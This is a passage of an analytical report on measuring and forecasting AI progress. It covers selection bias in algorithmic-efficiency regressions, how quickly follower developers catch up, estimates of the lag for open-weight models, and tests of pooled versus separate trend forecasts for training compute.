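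Some of the gains that Gundlach and colleagues treat as constant may also depend on scale. They assume that mixture-of-experts designs always save a factor of two. Forethought cites two studies that found larger gains, 7x at 10^22 FLOP in one and 20x at 10^20 in the other, both rising with compute. The gain from filtering training data may instead shrink as compute grows. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, which Forethought also cites, reports that filtering helps small models but becomes harmful with enough compute.

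*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) suggests that so many improvements favour large models partly because researchers expected compute to keep growing and developed methods suited to large training runs. With a fixed compute budget, they might instead find methods that work well in small runs, as some academic groups already do. Two equally inventive developers could then each have the better recipe at their own scale, and a comparison at a single scale would make one look more inventive.

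### When developers know more than the analyst

The 2024 regression assumes that all developers are equally efficient at a given date. Whitfill (2025), in *Note on Selection Bias in Observational Estimates of Algorithmic Progress*, points out that this rules out Anthropic having better algorithms than xAI in the same year. If such differences exist and developers account for them when planning training runs, the regression gives the wrong rate of progress.

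Whitfill works through the argument for the size of the training dataset, and the same algebra applies to compute. Let r be the yearly growth in efficiency, in natural logarithms, and let ε be how far a model's efficiency lies above or below the trend. Then

ln(reducible loss) = constant − β × (ln F + r × t + ε).

The analyst sees F and the date t, but not ε. The developer can learn something about ε from small experiments before it chooses F. Suppose compute grows by g a year in natural logarithms, and ε rises by λ for each unit by which ln F exceeds its trend:

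ε = λ × (ln F − g × t) + a part unrelated to compute or date.

Substituting this into the loss equation changes the coefficient on compute from β to β × (1 + λ), and the coefficient on the date from β × r to β × (r − λ × g). The analyst divides the second by the first, so

estimated rate = (r − λ × g) / (1 + λ).

The next table shows the result when efficiency truly grows 3x a year and compute 5x.

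| λ | Efficiency of a model with 10x the compute at the same date | Estimated efficiency growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.2x as high | 1.2x |
| 0.2 | 1.6x as high | 1.9x |
| 0 | Equal | 3.0x |
| −0.2 | 0.63x as high | 5.9x |
| −0.5 | 0.32x as high | 45x |

If models with better methods also tend to use more compute, the regression attributes some of the methods' benefit to compute and underestimates the rate of progress. It overestimates the rate if those models tend to use less compute. Whitfill proves that the bias has this direction if dataset size is growing over time, more data improves performance, true efficiency is rising, and λ is above −1.

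The sign of λ is hard to know. Whitfill suggests that companies with the largest datasets may also have the best algorithms, because both require strong engineering. That would make λ positive. But λ could be negative if a company whose algorithms are far ahead only wants to lead, because it can release the best model with a modest dataset and has no reason to use more.

In a simulation using the dates and dataset sizes from the 2024 study, Whitfill set the true rate at 0.45 a year, or about 1.6x. The regression estimated 0.165, or 1.2x a year, when the correlation between dataset size and unobserved quality was 0.5, and 0.93, or 2.5x a year, when it was −0.5. Whitfill warns against taking the sizes of these errors literally because they depend on how much quality is assumed to vary.

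Whitfill also tries to estimate the bias in the real data. Experiments that keep the algorithm fixed give a β for dataset size of about 0.37, while the 2024 regression gave about 0.04. If selection explains this gap, progress might be overstated by a factor of about nine on a log scale, which would reduce the 2024 estimate from 2.7x a year to 1.1x. Ho calls the argument potentially "quite a devastating rebuttal" of his own paper.

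But the ninefold figure is probably too pessimistic, because it corrects only the coefficient on dataset size, and in Whitfill's formula selection also changes the coefficient on the date. Correcting both would make true progress negative if datasets grew by more than about 13% a year, and they grew much faster than that. Selection is therefore unlikely to explain the whole gap between 0.04 and 0.37. Whitfill presents the figure as a first pass and says the two results could differ for many other reasons.

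### When family intercepts help

Giving each family its own intercept removes the bias if the family's quality stays a constant distance from the common trend. Suppose one developer always uses ten times as much compute as another and is always twice as efficient. For both, compute grows 5x a year and efficiency grows 3x. A pooled regression on compute and date has a λ of 0.30 and estimates efficiency growth of only 1.6x a year. Adding an intercept for each developer removes the constant difference in quality.

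But the intercepts make it harder to separate compute from date, because they remove the comparison between developers with different amounts of compute. The regression then depends on models that depart from a developer's usual trend, such as smaller versions released alongside its flagships.

Family intercepts don't help when quality changes between releases and the developer responds by changing its compute. Suppose two developers each improve their efficiency by 3x and increase their compute by 5x a year on average. When their methods are twice as efficient as the trend predicts, the first developer trains a model with four times the compute its trend predicts, while the second uses a quarter. Both do the opposite when their methods are less efficient than the trend predicts.

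These choices correspond to λ values of 0.5 and −0.5. Even with separate fits, the regression estimates that the first developer's efficiency grows 1.2x a year and the second's 45x. The example is extreme, but developers can respond in either direction. OpenAI applied its new reasoning methods to GPT-5, which had a smaller training run than GPT-4.5.

If one developer's lead in quality grows every year, that developer really is progressing faster, and the model needs a separate rate for it as well as a separate intercept.

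An analyst can avoid much of the selection problem by estimating k from models that share a recipe, as Ho and colleagues do with the Llama families. But this k may be wrong for a newer recipe, which brings back the problem of scale-dependent gains.

As another remedy, Whitfill suggests an instrument, which is something that changes how much compute developers use without affecting the quality of their algorithms. Chip export controls restrict compute for reasons unrelated to a developer's latest results, but they can also affect which algorithms a developer looks for. Josephson describes how DeepSeek, with limited access to advanced chips, relied on algorithmic improvements to train DeepSeek-V3. The model's final run took 2.8 million chip-hours, compared with 30.8 million on more powerful chips for Llama 3.1 405B. If the shortage encouraged those improvements, export controls wouldn't be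 a valid instrument.

### Retraining old and new recipes

An experiment avoids selection because the researcher chooses the compute. To compare two developers, the researcher would take an old and a new recipe from each, retrain all four at several compute budgets, and measure how much compute each new recipe saves over its predecessor. The possible explanations predict different results:

| Explanation | Saving from each developer's new recipe |
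|---|---|
| One developer truly improved faster | Larger for that developer at every budget |
| Gains depend on scale, and one developer scaled faster | Equal for both at the same budget, and larger at higher budgets |
| Developers chose compute according to unobserved quality | Equal for both at the same budget, although estimates from released models differ |
| Developers invented for different scales | Larger for one at small budgets and for the other at large ones |

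The second and third explanations can both be true. If they are, the savings would still be equal at each budget, and the researcher would have to check whether the remaining difference in the released models disappears after accounting for their scale.

The closest existing experiment is *pretraining progress is mostly data* (2026), published on Dwarkesh Patel's website. It retrained publicly known model recipes from 2019 to 2025, ranging from GPT-2 to OLMo-2, at five compute budgets between 10^17 and 10^19 FLOP. It combined the recipes with public datasets from the same years and tested the resulting models on ten fairly easy benchmarks.

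At 10^19 FLOP, better model recipes improved efficiency 3.7x and better data improved it 12x. Changing both together improved efficiency by 1.57x a year, with a one-standard-deviation interval of 1.49x to 1.65x. That is about 15x over six years, well below the 44x from multiplying the separate gains, so the two gains seem to overlap. The team still considers them mostly independent because a simple sum of model and data effects explained 88% of the variation in benchmark scores at one budget.

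A rougher comparison gives a similar pace. According to Byrnes, a small model, nanochat, can be trained to match GPT-2 on a set of reasoning and knowledge tasks for about $73, compared with about $43,000 seven years earlier. He guesses that cheaper hardware accounts for a factor of 6 in the saving, optimised software for 2.5, better learning algorithms for 5 and better data for 8. Algorithms and data together give a factor of 40, or about 1.7x a year.

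Both rates are well below the 2024 estimate of 2.7x a year, as we would expect if many gains appear only at larger scales. But other differences could also explain the lower rates. The retraining experiment uses one recipe and one dataset to represent each year, and leaves out improvements from synthetic data, new data sources and post-training. It also doesn't compare families, because the recipes come from several developers and it doesn't follow any one developer over time.

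A test of families would need a wide range of compute budgets. With exponents of 0.05 and 0.06, the saving grows by a factor of 1.6 for each tenfold increase in compute. A researcher who can measure each saving with a standard error of 30% would need two budgets that differ by a factor of about 40 to detect that growth at two standard errors. Detecting a difference between two developers' savings would require more precise measurements or more training runs.

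The researcher would also have to tune every recipe at every scale, because a poorly tuned old recipe makes a developer's progress look faster than it was. Researchers long thought that stochastic gradient descent, an older optimiser, was inherently worse for Transformers than Adam, until a study found that suitable settings almost closed the gap. Outside researchers can run the test only on recipes that developers publish in enough detail, including the training data, so they cannot test the leading closed models.

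## Do followers progress faster than leaders, and does it last?

Even when one developer really is progressing faster than another, the difference may be temporary. A follower can progress faster than the leader because it can copy published methods, train on the outputs of better models, or spend on a scale that others have already shown to be worthwhile. These advantages shrink as the follower catches up, so its early rate of progress is a poor guide to its later rate.

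### A growth rate that depends on the gap

A simple catch-up model adds a term for the gap to the growth rate of the frontier:

follower's growth = g + λ × G.

Here g is the frontier's growth in orders of magnitude (OOM) a year, G is how many OOM the follower is behind, and λ is the speed of catch-up (a different quantity from the λ in Whitfill's formula). The gap therefore shrinks by λ × G a year, which gives

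G(t) = G(0) × exp(−λ × t).

In this example, the frontier grows 5x a year, the follower starts 2 orders of magnitude behind, and λ is 0.3 a year. The last column extrapolates the follower's initial growth rate.

| Year | Gap (OOM) | Follower's growth a year | Gap closed so far (OOM) | Predicted from the first rate (OOM) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.00 | 20x | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1.48 | 14x | 0.5 | 0.6 |
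| 2 | 1.10 | 11x | 0.9 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.60 | 7.6x | 1.4 | 2.4 |

In the model, the follower narrows the gap with the leader by 1.4 orders of magnitude over four years, but the extrapolation predicts 2.4, a tenfold error. It also predicts that the follower overtakes the leader after 3.3 years, which never happens in the model.

Waiting for more data doesn't help much if the forecaster still fits a straight line. The follower grows by an average of 11x a year over the first four years. At that rate it would close the gap by another 1.4 orders of magnitude by year 8, but in the model it closes it by only 0.4, so the forecast is again off by almost tenfold.

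Partial pooling doesn't solve the problem either. It pulls a family's rate toward the average based on how noisy the rate is, regardless of how far behind the family is. A follower with a long, regular record would therefore keep most of its fast estimated rate just as it was about to slow down. The model has to include each family's gap to the leader as a predictor.

When an analyst estimates λ, errors in the data can look like catch-up. If the compute estimate for a family's first model is 3x too low, the family seems to start 0.48 OOM further behind, and its growth over the next two years seems 0.24 OOM a year faster. Errors like this produce an apparent λ of 0.5 a year even if no family is catching up. Using different models to measure the gap and the growth avoids this.

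### Language models caught up in compute around 2020

The clearest case in the compute data of followers growing faster than leaders is a whole field, language models. Epoch AI estimated that the training compute of notable language models grew 9.5x a year from June 2017 to May 2024 (90% interval 7.4x to 12.2x). They started well below the largest systems in other domains, so their compute could grow quickly without anyone building a record-breaking cluster.

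Training compute for the largest language models grew more slowly once they reached the frontier of all AI. For the ten largest language models at each date, Epoch AI's preferred trend changes slope in June 2020, close to the release of GPT-3, and then rises 5.0x a year. A single straight line through the same models gives 10.0x a year. If the models were spread evenly over the period, the two figures would imply growth of roughly 25x to 30x a year before the break and a starting gap to the frontier of about 2 orders of magnitude.

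The evidence for some slowdown among the largest models is strong. Allowing a change of slope improved the BIC by 15 points and was better than a straight line in 98% of the resampled data sets. It also reduced the cross-validation error from 0.51 to 0.42. But the details are uncertain:

| Trend for the ten largest language models | BIC | Date of the break (90% interval) | Growth afterwards (90% interval) |
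|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | 151.2 | – | 10.0x (8.3x to 12.0x) |
| Change of slope | 136.3 | June 2020 (April 2019 to December 2021) | 5.0x (3.1x to 7.3x) |
| Change of slope with a jump | 135.7 | June 2020 (January 2019 to February 2022) | 6.7x (3.5x to 9.3x) |

The last two trends fit about equally well, although later growth is a third higher in one than in the other. The break could have come at almost any time within a period of nearly three years. We would expect this if growth slowed gradually, as in the catch-up model, but the fitted trend had to put the whole change at one date.

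The slowdown doesn't show up in the data set of all notable language models, where adding a change of slope made the BIC 10 points worse and was preferred in only 23% of the resamples. These models vary much more in size, which may hide the change. A forecaster who looked only at this larger data set would have kept the 9.5x trend.

GPT-3 used about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. Growth of 9.5x a year from there gives 1.6 × 10^26 FLOP for March 2023, when GPT-4 came out. That is 8 times Epoch AI's estimate of 2 × 10^25 for GPT-4, whereas growth of 5x a year gives 3 × 10^25. The slower rate also seems to have lasted, since the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) still puts growth for the most compute-intensive models at about 5x a year.

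### How quickly followers need less compute

Catch-up also affects algorithmic efficiency. The compute a follower needs to match an existing model can fall much faster than the compute needed to advance the frontier. *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) tries to measure how fast the follower's requirement falls. Its author is Aaron Scher, of the Technical Governance Team at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

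Scher took capability scores from the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, an average of ten benchmarks, and training compute from Epoch AI, using only estimates labelled "Confident" or "Likely". For every fifth point on the index, he found the first model to reach that score and each later model that reached it with less compute than any before. The slope of a line through these models' log compute over time is the rate of catch-up at that score. Ho and colleagues used a similar method as a rough check and found a median of about 10x a year.

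| Score reached | Record-setting models | Yearly fall in compute | Scher's weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 7 | 16x | 5 |
| 10 | 3 | 70x | 5 |
| 15 | 6 | 11x | 8 |
| 20 | 8 | 9x | 9 |
| 25 | 7 | 210x | 9 |
| 30 | 5 | 17x | 8 |
| 35 | 5 | 26x | 8 |
| 40 | 6 | 16x | 8 |
| 45 | 6 | 30,000x | 8 |
| 50 | 2 | 2x | 0 |
| 55 | 2 | 11x | 0 |
| 60 | 2 | 6x | 0 |

The median is 16x a year. The weighted geometric mean is 57x, which Scher rounds to 60x. He chose the weights by judgement, giving less weight to the lowest levels because the data contain few weak models from before GPT-4, and more to levels with many record-setters.

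The 60x weighted mean depends heavily on these choices. It falls to 25x without the level at 45, and to 30x if all twelve levels are weighted equally. The median is about 16x with or without the three zero-weight levels, so it summarizes these data better.

Taking other research into account, Scher expected about 20x for the following year rather than 60x, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x.

### The debate about the estimate

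Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher at Google DeepMind, argued that the result came mainly from Llama 3.1 405B and Grok 3. He thought their developers had used a lot of compute to make up for inefficient methods, so later models could easily match them with less. He suggested reporting one rate for catching up with Grok or Llama and another for catching up with GPT, Claude or Gemini. This is an objection to pooling, since a single rate may describe neither group.

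The level at 45 is an example of what worried him. Grok 3 reached it first, using 3.5 × 10^26 FLOP by Epoch AI's estimate. Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached it a week later with an estimated 3.3 × 10^25 FLOP. As with GPT-5 and Grok 4, the gap reflects a difference in efficiency between two developers, not a week of progress.

Scher reran the analysis without Grok 3 and Llama 3.1 405B. The weighted mean fell only from 57x to 44x, and the median stayed at 16x. Even at level 45, the fall was still more than 3,000x a year without Grok 3. Shah accepted that his claim about the two models was wrong, though he thought the drop in the weighted mean was large for removing so few data points.

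His other objection was that the method is unreliable because its results are so scattered. With only the most confident compute estimates, the rates at different levels range from 1.2x to 19,000x a year. With all estimates, including the one for Grok 4, the rate at one level is above 10^16x a year. Scher agreed that no single number deserved much confidence, but argued that most of the results were well above the 3x a year he had previously believed. Shah also thought 3x was too low for catch-up.

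The method is especially vulnerable to errors because it selects record-setters. A compute estimate that is far too low sets a new record and makes the line steeper, while one that is far too high usually has no effect. An early version of the analysis gave about 200x a year because the database contained a few wrong estimates, which Scher then corrected.

Shah gave further reasons to think the measure overstates real progress. Developers of later models are more likely to have tuned them to the benchmarks, and test questions are more likely to have leaked into the training data. Many later models also produce long chains of reasoning before they answer, which replaces some training compute with inference compute. Scher replied that reasoning methods are a form of algorithmic progress, as the Transformer was, but he accepted that the comparison may be improper if the models differ greatly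 in inference compute.

In the end their forecasts were close. DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp had reached a score of 65.9 in September 2025 with an estimated 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP. For the most efficient model to reach 65 a year later, Scher predicted 1.9 × 10^23, a 20-fold fall, and Shah about 3 × 10^23, a 13-fold fall. Settling the question would require the old version of the index. By June 2026, Artificial Analysis had moved to a version on which the leading closed model scored only 60, according to yaroslavvb (2026), in *How far behind is open-source AI?*

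### Why an estimate from prices is much lower

In *The Price of Progress*, Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues (2025) estimated that efficiency grew about 3x a year over roughly the same period. They measured the cost of running a model on a benchmark as the number of tokens it uses multiplied by the price per token. For each benchmark, they fitted the logarithm of this cost to the model's score and the date, using prices from April 2024 to November 2025. The main sample contains only models that no earlier model had beaten on both score and cost.

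The price of reaching a fixed score fell 5.3x a year on GPQA Diamond, a test of graduate-level science, and 11.7x a year on a set of competition mathematics problems. Some of this could reflect shrinking profit margins. Repeating the fit with open-weight models lowered the rates to 4.6x and 4.7x. Any company can download and host these models, so competition should keep their prices close to cost. Dividing by hardware improvements of about 1.4x a year left 3.2x for science and 3.3x for mathematics, with 90% intervals of 1.5x to 6.8x and 1.4x to 7.9x.

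This estimate also describes record-setters. When Gundlach and colleagues included every open-weight model with a science score, the hardware-adjusted figure was 0.85x (interval 0.4x to 1.7x), which would mean costs had risen slightly.

A newer model can need much less training compute than an older one and still be more expensive to run. Scher compares Qwen2.5-72B with Qwen3-30B-A3B, which Alibaba released about seven and a half months later. The newer model performs better and took 11 times less compute to train, equivalent to a reduction of about 47x a year. But it used seven times as many output tokens on the index, and by Scher's rough estimate it cost $38 to test, compared with $3.40 for the older model.

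The two rates should differ even without extra reasoning. Cost per token is roughly proportional to a model's parameter count, but training compute is roughly proportional to the square of that count if developers scale training tokens with parameters. By this rule, a 3.2x yearly fall in running cost corresponds to about a 10x fall in training compute, and Scher's median of 16x corresponds to only a 4x fall in running cost. The rule is crude because many developers now train small models on far more data than it assumes, but the two estimates conflict much less than they seem to.

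The choice of rate matters in a forecast. Tadepalli, whose main efficiency figure comes from the price study, points out that existing estimates differ by an order of magnitude. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could restrain advanced AI, cites a range of 3x to 60x a year. A hundredfold fall in the compute requirement would take 4.2 years at the lowest rate and 1.1 years at the highest. The catch-up rate in training compute is the relevant one for a limit on who can train a model of a known capability.

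That rate doesn't apply to the frontier, because some of the follower's savings depend on models the leader has already trained. In *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (2026), progress shared by all developers improved compute efficiency 7.5x over the period studied, while the compute needed for modest capabilities fell by up to 8,000x. Differences between developers reached 61x, which combines with the shared progress to give only about 460x, so at least another 17x must have come from innovations in particular models.

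### How followers catch up

Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026) considers how developers with about a tenth of the leaders' compute could stay competitive. They could invent better methods, copy the leaders' methods, or train on the outputs of the leaders' models. Each of these narrows the gap only if it helps followers more than leaders.

Epoch AI doubts that followers invent faster than leaders. Scarce compute may push followers toward efficient designs, but testing ideas takes compute, and leaders can pay more for researchers. Scaling laws and reasoning models, for example, came from companies with plenty of compute.

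Copying is easier than inventing, partly because the follower already knows that the method works. After DeepMind announced AlphaFold 2, its system for predicting protein structures, a small academic team used limited public information to come fairly close to its performance within seven months. Several developers produced reasoning models within months of OpenAI's o1. One of these, DeepSeek-R1, took an estimated 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train, compared with a speculative estimate of 4 × 10^25 for o1. But leaders can copy too, especially from followers that publish their models. A copied method also still requires a new training run, and the leader can move further ahead during that time.

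Distillation favours followers more clearly, because only they have a better model to learn from. It can take surprisingly little data. DeepSeek distilled R1 into smaller Qwen2.5 models with about 4 billion tokens, while MiniMax may have obtained around 100 billion from Anthropic's Claude, based on Anthropic's allegations. The R1 results show how much of the teacher's performance survives:

| Model | Active parameters | AIME (mathematics) | MATH | GPQA Diamond (science) |
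|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 37 billion | 79.8% | 97.3% | 71.5% |
| Distilled Qwen | 32 billion | 72.6% | 94.3% | 62.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 14 billion | 69.7% | 93.9% | 59.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 7 billion | 55.5% | 92.8% | 49.1% |
| Distilled Qwen | 1.5 billion | 28.9% | 83.9% | 33.8% |

The 7-billion-parameter model lost fewer than five points on MATH but more than 22 on the science test, so an estimate of catch-up based on MATH alone would greatly overstate how much distillation helps. Epoch AI thinks distillation can reduce the compute needed across a broad range of tasks several-fold, but probably not tenfold.

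Copying and distillation both fit the catch-up model, because a follower gains most from them when it is far behind. A follower can't copy a method that nobody has invented or distil a capability that no existing model has.

Tuning to benchmarks, by contrast, can raise a follower's scores more than it improves the model's usefulness. One way to detect it is to compare scores on public tests, whose questions developers can see, with scores on private ones. *How far behind are open models?*, a 2026 analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that open-weight models trailed closed ones by 4–6 months on public tests but 8–10 months on private ones.

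Two problems could exaggerate how far open models lag on private tests. Testers often run open models through outside hosting companies to keep the questions secret, and technical faults at those companies can lower the scores. OpenAI also has access to most of the problems in FrontierMath, one of the private benchmarks, which could make the closed models look better. Still, the difference between private and ordinary benchmarks suggests that ordinary scores overstate how closely followers trail.

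### How far behind followers are

Epoch AI found that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months between January 2023 and October 2025 on its own capability index, which combines many benchmarks. It put the lag at four months for January to May 2026. The four-month estimate counts an open model as having caught up if it beats the older closed model in at least 5% of resampled data sets. If the open model's central score has to be higher than the closed model's, the lag is six months.

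Lags on particular skills are somewhat longer. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports a lag of 6–7 months in cyber capabilities in October 2026, and about 7 months on a test of visual reasoning about furniture assembly. According to Epoch AI, Chinese models, many of which are open-weight, trailed American ones by an average of 7 months (range 4 to 14) from 2023 to the end of 2025.

| Followers and measure | Period | Lag behind the leaders |
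|---|---|---|
| Open-weight models, capability index | January 2023 to October 2025 | 3 months |
| Open-weight models, capability index | January to May 2026 | 4 months (6 on the stricter rule) |
| Open-weight models, public benchmarks | 2026 | 4–6 months |
| Open-weight models, private benchmarks | 2026 | 8–10 months |
| Open-weight models, cyber capabilities | October 2026 | 6–7 months |
| Chinese models, capability index | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months |

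These lags measure how long ago the leaders reached the follower's present level, not how long the follower will need to reach the leaders' current level. yaroslavvb found that in June 2026, the open model GLM-5.2 matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier on the Artificial Analysis index. But GLM-5.2 scored 51, while the best closed model at the time scored 60. Developers may also have better unreleased models, which would make the true gap larger.

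The lags are short considering the difference in compute. Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu AI (Z.ai) combined. Epoch AI estimates that a single training run used 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP for the Chinese open model Kimi K2.5 and, speculatively, 6.6 × 10^25 FLOP for GPT-5, about 11 times as much.

If frontier effective compute grows 15x a year, as in the earlier example, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute and equal efficiency would be about 10 months behind. A four-month lag corresponds to only 2.5x less effective compute, so the follower would have to be 4 times as efficient as the leader. With a nine-month lag, as on the private tests, it would have to be only 1.3 times as efficient. Our estimate of how much followers gain from copying and distillation therefore depends heavily on which benchmarks we trust.

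### What a steady lag implies about growth rates

If a follower always stands where the leader stood six months ago, the two are progressing at the same rate. More generally,

follower's rate = leader's rate × (1 − yearly change in the lag),

with the lag in years and the leader's rate taken from the time when it was at the follower's present level. The increase from three to four months on Epoch AI's index took place over about 21 months, measured between the midpoints of the two periods. It implies that open-weight models gained capability about 95% as fast as closed ones, a difference well within the uncertainty of the method.

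The private benchmarks suggest a larger difference. The lag was smallest around January 2025, when DeepSeek-R1 matched results that OpenAI's o1-preview had achieved about four months earlier. If the lag grew from four months to nine over the next year and a half, open-weight models progressed about 70% as fast as closed ones. The starting point for this estimate comes from a single pair of models, but *How far behind are open models?* shows the gap widening since then on both kinds of benchmark.

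Followers did not progress faster than leaders in either case after early 2025, even though they needed far less compute each year to match an older model. These findings are compatible because the 16x rate measures how quickly the compute needed to reach an existing capability falls, while the lag depends on how quickly the leader improves.

If training compute grew 2.9x a year in China and 4.8x elsewhere, as estimated earlier, Chinese developers needed to multiply their efficiency each year by a factor about 1.7 times as large as other developers did to keep the lag constant, assuming the same return to compute. Epoch AI leans toward a simpler explanation, that the gap in total compute hasn't changed much, but says there isn't enough data to be sure.

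The basic catch-up model can't explain a steady lag, because its gap shrinks toward zero. It can if the follower would grow more slowly than the leader on its own. The gap then settles where the help from catching up exactly offsets the slower growth:

steady gap = (leader's growth − follower's own growth) / λ.

Suppose the leader grows 0.70 OOM a year, the follower would grow 0.55 OOM a year without anyone to learn from, and λ is 0.3. The gap settles at 0.5 OOM, a lag of about nine months, and both then grow at 0.70 OOM a year. A trend fitted to the follower's record would show 5x growth a year, although only 3.5x comes from the follower's own efforts.

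The distinction matters if leaders stop publishing their methods or keep their best models to themselves. With λ at zero, the follower in this example would slow to 3.5x a year, and its lag would grow from nine months to about 19 months over four years. A forecast based only on the follower's past growth rate would miss this change.

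## Which model forecasts better?

In theory, partial pooling should forecast at least as well as separate fits or a common slope. No published study appears to have tested this on AI training compute, so the evidence comes from economics and a few partial tests on AI data.

### How a fair test would work

The analyst picks a past date, say the end of 2021, and fits each model only to what a forecaster could have known then. This excludes later releases, later corrections to compute estimates, and any choice that depends on knowing the outcome, such as where to put a break in the trend. The newest records need particular care because databases lag behind releases. Kumar and Manning (2025) left the 2024 data out of *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* for this reason, although they wrote it in April 2025.

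The analyst then uses each model to forecast one, two and three years ahead, moves the date forward and repeats. The error is log10(forecast / outcome), so a forecast that is ten times too high has an error of +1 order of magnitude (OOM). Ordinary cross-validation can't replace this test because it predicts the omitted AI models partly from later ones.

The test should also check how often outcomes fall inside the 90% intervals. Out of 20 independent forecasts, about 18 should, though anything from 16 to 20 would be unsurprising.

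Some families have more irregular records than others, and their large errors could dominate the score. *How predictable is technological progress?* (2015), which tests forecasts for many technologies, divides each error by the technology's own volatility before combining them. It treats the logarithm of cost as a random walk with a steady drift. If an analyst estimates the drift from m yearly steps, and each step varies around it with standard deviation K, the variance of the error h years ahead is

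K² × (h + h² / m).

The first term comes from future shocks and the second from the error in the estimated drift. With K = 0.2 OOM and four yearly steps, the typical error is 0.22 OOM after one year and 0.46 OOM after three years.

In a second version of the test, the analyst holds out a whole family, fits the statistical model to the others, and then forecasts the held-out family after seeing none, one or two of its AI models. A separate fit needs at least two AI models to estimate a family's growth rate, so partial pooling should have its largest advantage here.

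Suppose each family has five models over four years, with a scatter of 0.5 OOM, and the forecast is for three years after the last model. The table gives the typical error in OOM, calculated from the formulas in earlier sections, assuming that the analyst knows the average rate and the spread of the true rates (tau).

| True tau (OOM a year) | Separate fits | Common slope | Partial pooling |
|---|---|---|---|
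| 0.1 | 0.96 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| 0.2 | 0.96 | 1.14 | 0.83 |
| 0.3 | 0.96 | 1.60 | 0.89 |

Partial pooling always forecasts best here, but sometimes by very little. If tau is 0.1, it would take roughly 115 independent forecasts to show at two standard errors that partial pooling beats the common slope, and about 55 to show that the common slope beats separate fits. A test with five developers has far fewer, and the forecast errors aren't independent, since a chip shortage would affect all five developers in the same year.

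### The closest comparison comes from economics

Pesaran, Pick and Timmermann (2024) compared these approaches in *Forecasting with panel data*, using house prices in 362 American metropolitan areas and 187 categories of consumer prices. For partial pooling, they used an empirical Bayes method, which estimates the spread between series from the data.

For house prices, separate fits gave the largest errors in more than half of areas. Pooling reduced the average squared error by 8%, and partial pooling beat separate fits in over 90% of areas. For consumer prices, separate fits were the worst method for 44% of categories and full pooling for 40%, although full pooling was also the best for 20%. Partial pooling beat separate fits for 98% of categories and was never the worst method.

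Simulations by Pesaran and colleagues help explain the pattern. Full pooling was most accurate when all series had the same parameters, and a model with a common slope did well when only the levels differed. In the other cases, partial pooling and weighted averages of the pooled and separate forecasts did best.

Pooling lost its advantage in forecasting house prices when the explanatory variables were close to their sample averages. In a compute trend, however, the explanatory variable is the date, and future dates are always outside the sample, so errors in the slope strongly affect the forecast.

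But the economic data had hundreds of series, enough to estimate the spread between them well, and the forecasts were for only one period ahead. With three to five AI developers, the estimate of tau is poor, so partial pooling would probably have a smaller advantage.

### Forecasts of the largest training runs

The longest partial test on compute starts from GPT-3, which used 3 × 10^23 FLOP in May 2020. In its 2024 report, Epoch AI fitted growth rates to data from before mid-2020 and got 3.2x a year for all notable models and 6.9x for frontier models. The table shows GPT-3's compute projected at these rates to the release dates of GPT-4 (an estimated 2 × 10^25 FLOP) and Gemini Ultra (5 × 10^25), with errors in orders of magnitude (OOM).

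| Growth a year | Forecast for March 2023 | Error | Forecast for December 2023 | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3.2x, all notable models | 8 × 10^24 | −0.41 | 2 × 10^25 | −0.45 |
| 6.9x, frontier models | 7 × 10^25 | +0.52 | 3 × 10^26 | +0.71 |
| 4x, using later data | 1 × 10^25 | −0.14 | 4 × 10^25 | −0.11 |
| 5x, using later data | 3 × 10^25 | +0.13 | 8 × 10^25 | +0.22 |

The last two rows are much closer, but they aren't forecasts, because the rates of 4x and 5x come from data that run to 2024 and include the two models being predicted.

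Epoch AI considers the range between the two earlier rates reasonably consistent with what happened. That range contains both GPT-4 and Gemini Ultra, but by December 2023 it spans a factor of 15. Neither rate's own interval contains either model. For December 2023, the 90% interval for the notable-model rate, 2.7x to 3.8x, gives at most 3.2 × 10^25 FLOP, which is too low for Gemini Ultra, and the interval for the frontier rate, 5.9x to 8.0x, gives at least 1.5 × 10^26, which is too high. These intervals cover only the uncertainty in a straight line's slope, so they leave out the scatter of individual models and any change in the trend.

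The geometric mean of the two rates, 4.7x a year, would have missed Gemini Ultra's training compute by only 0.13 OOM. This is weak evidence for averaging forecasts, since the average was close only because the two forecasts' errors had opposite signs.

The 3.4-month doubling time that Amodei and Hernandez published in 2018 was even less accurate. According to *"AI and Compute" trend isn't predictive of what is happening*, staying on that trend until spring 2021 would have taken a training run about 100 times as large as GPT-3's, an error of two orders of magnitude in three years. Even this result depends on which compute estimates are used. An earlier estimate of 2.4 × 10^24 FLOP for DeepMind's AlphaStar would have left the trend roughly on track. The post used about 2 × 10^23, which a commenter corrected to 6 × 10^22.

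A projection that Epoch AI published in 2022 can now be tested without hindsight. It fitted one trend to milestone models since 2010 and simulated a gradual return to slower growth. It projected that the largest model in 2025 would use 8 × 10^25 FLOP, with a range of 2 × 10^25 to 1.4 × 10^26. Grok 4, released in July 2025, used about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, which was outside the range and 0.8 orders of magnitude above the projection. Epoch AI had stressed that the projection extrapolated historical trends and was not its best guess. The simulation varied the growth rates and the date of the slowdown, but it did not model developers separately, so it could not represent an unusually ambitious one moving ahead of the others, as xAI did with Grok 4 after its founding in 2023.

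The later frontier rate has done better so far. In 2024, Epoch AI recommended 4–5x a year as the baseline for future growth. Starting from Gemini Ultra in December 2023, that rate gives a range of 4.6 × 10^26 to 6.6 × 10^26 FLOP for July 2025, which includes the estimate for Grok 4. This is only one outcome, about a year after the recommendation.

### A small test on OpenAI's flagship models

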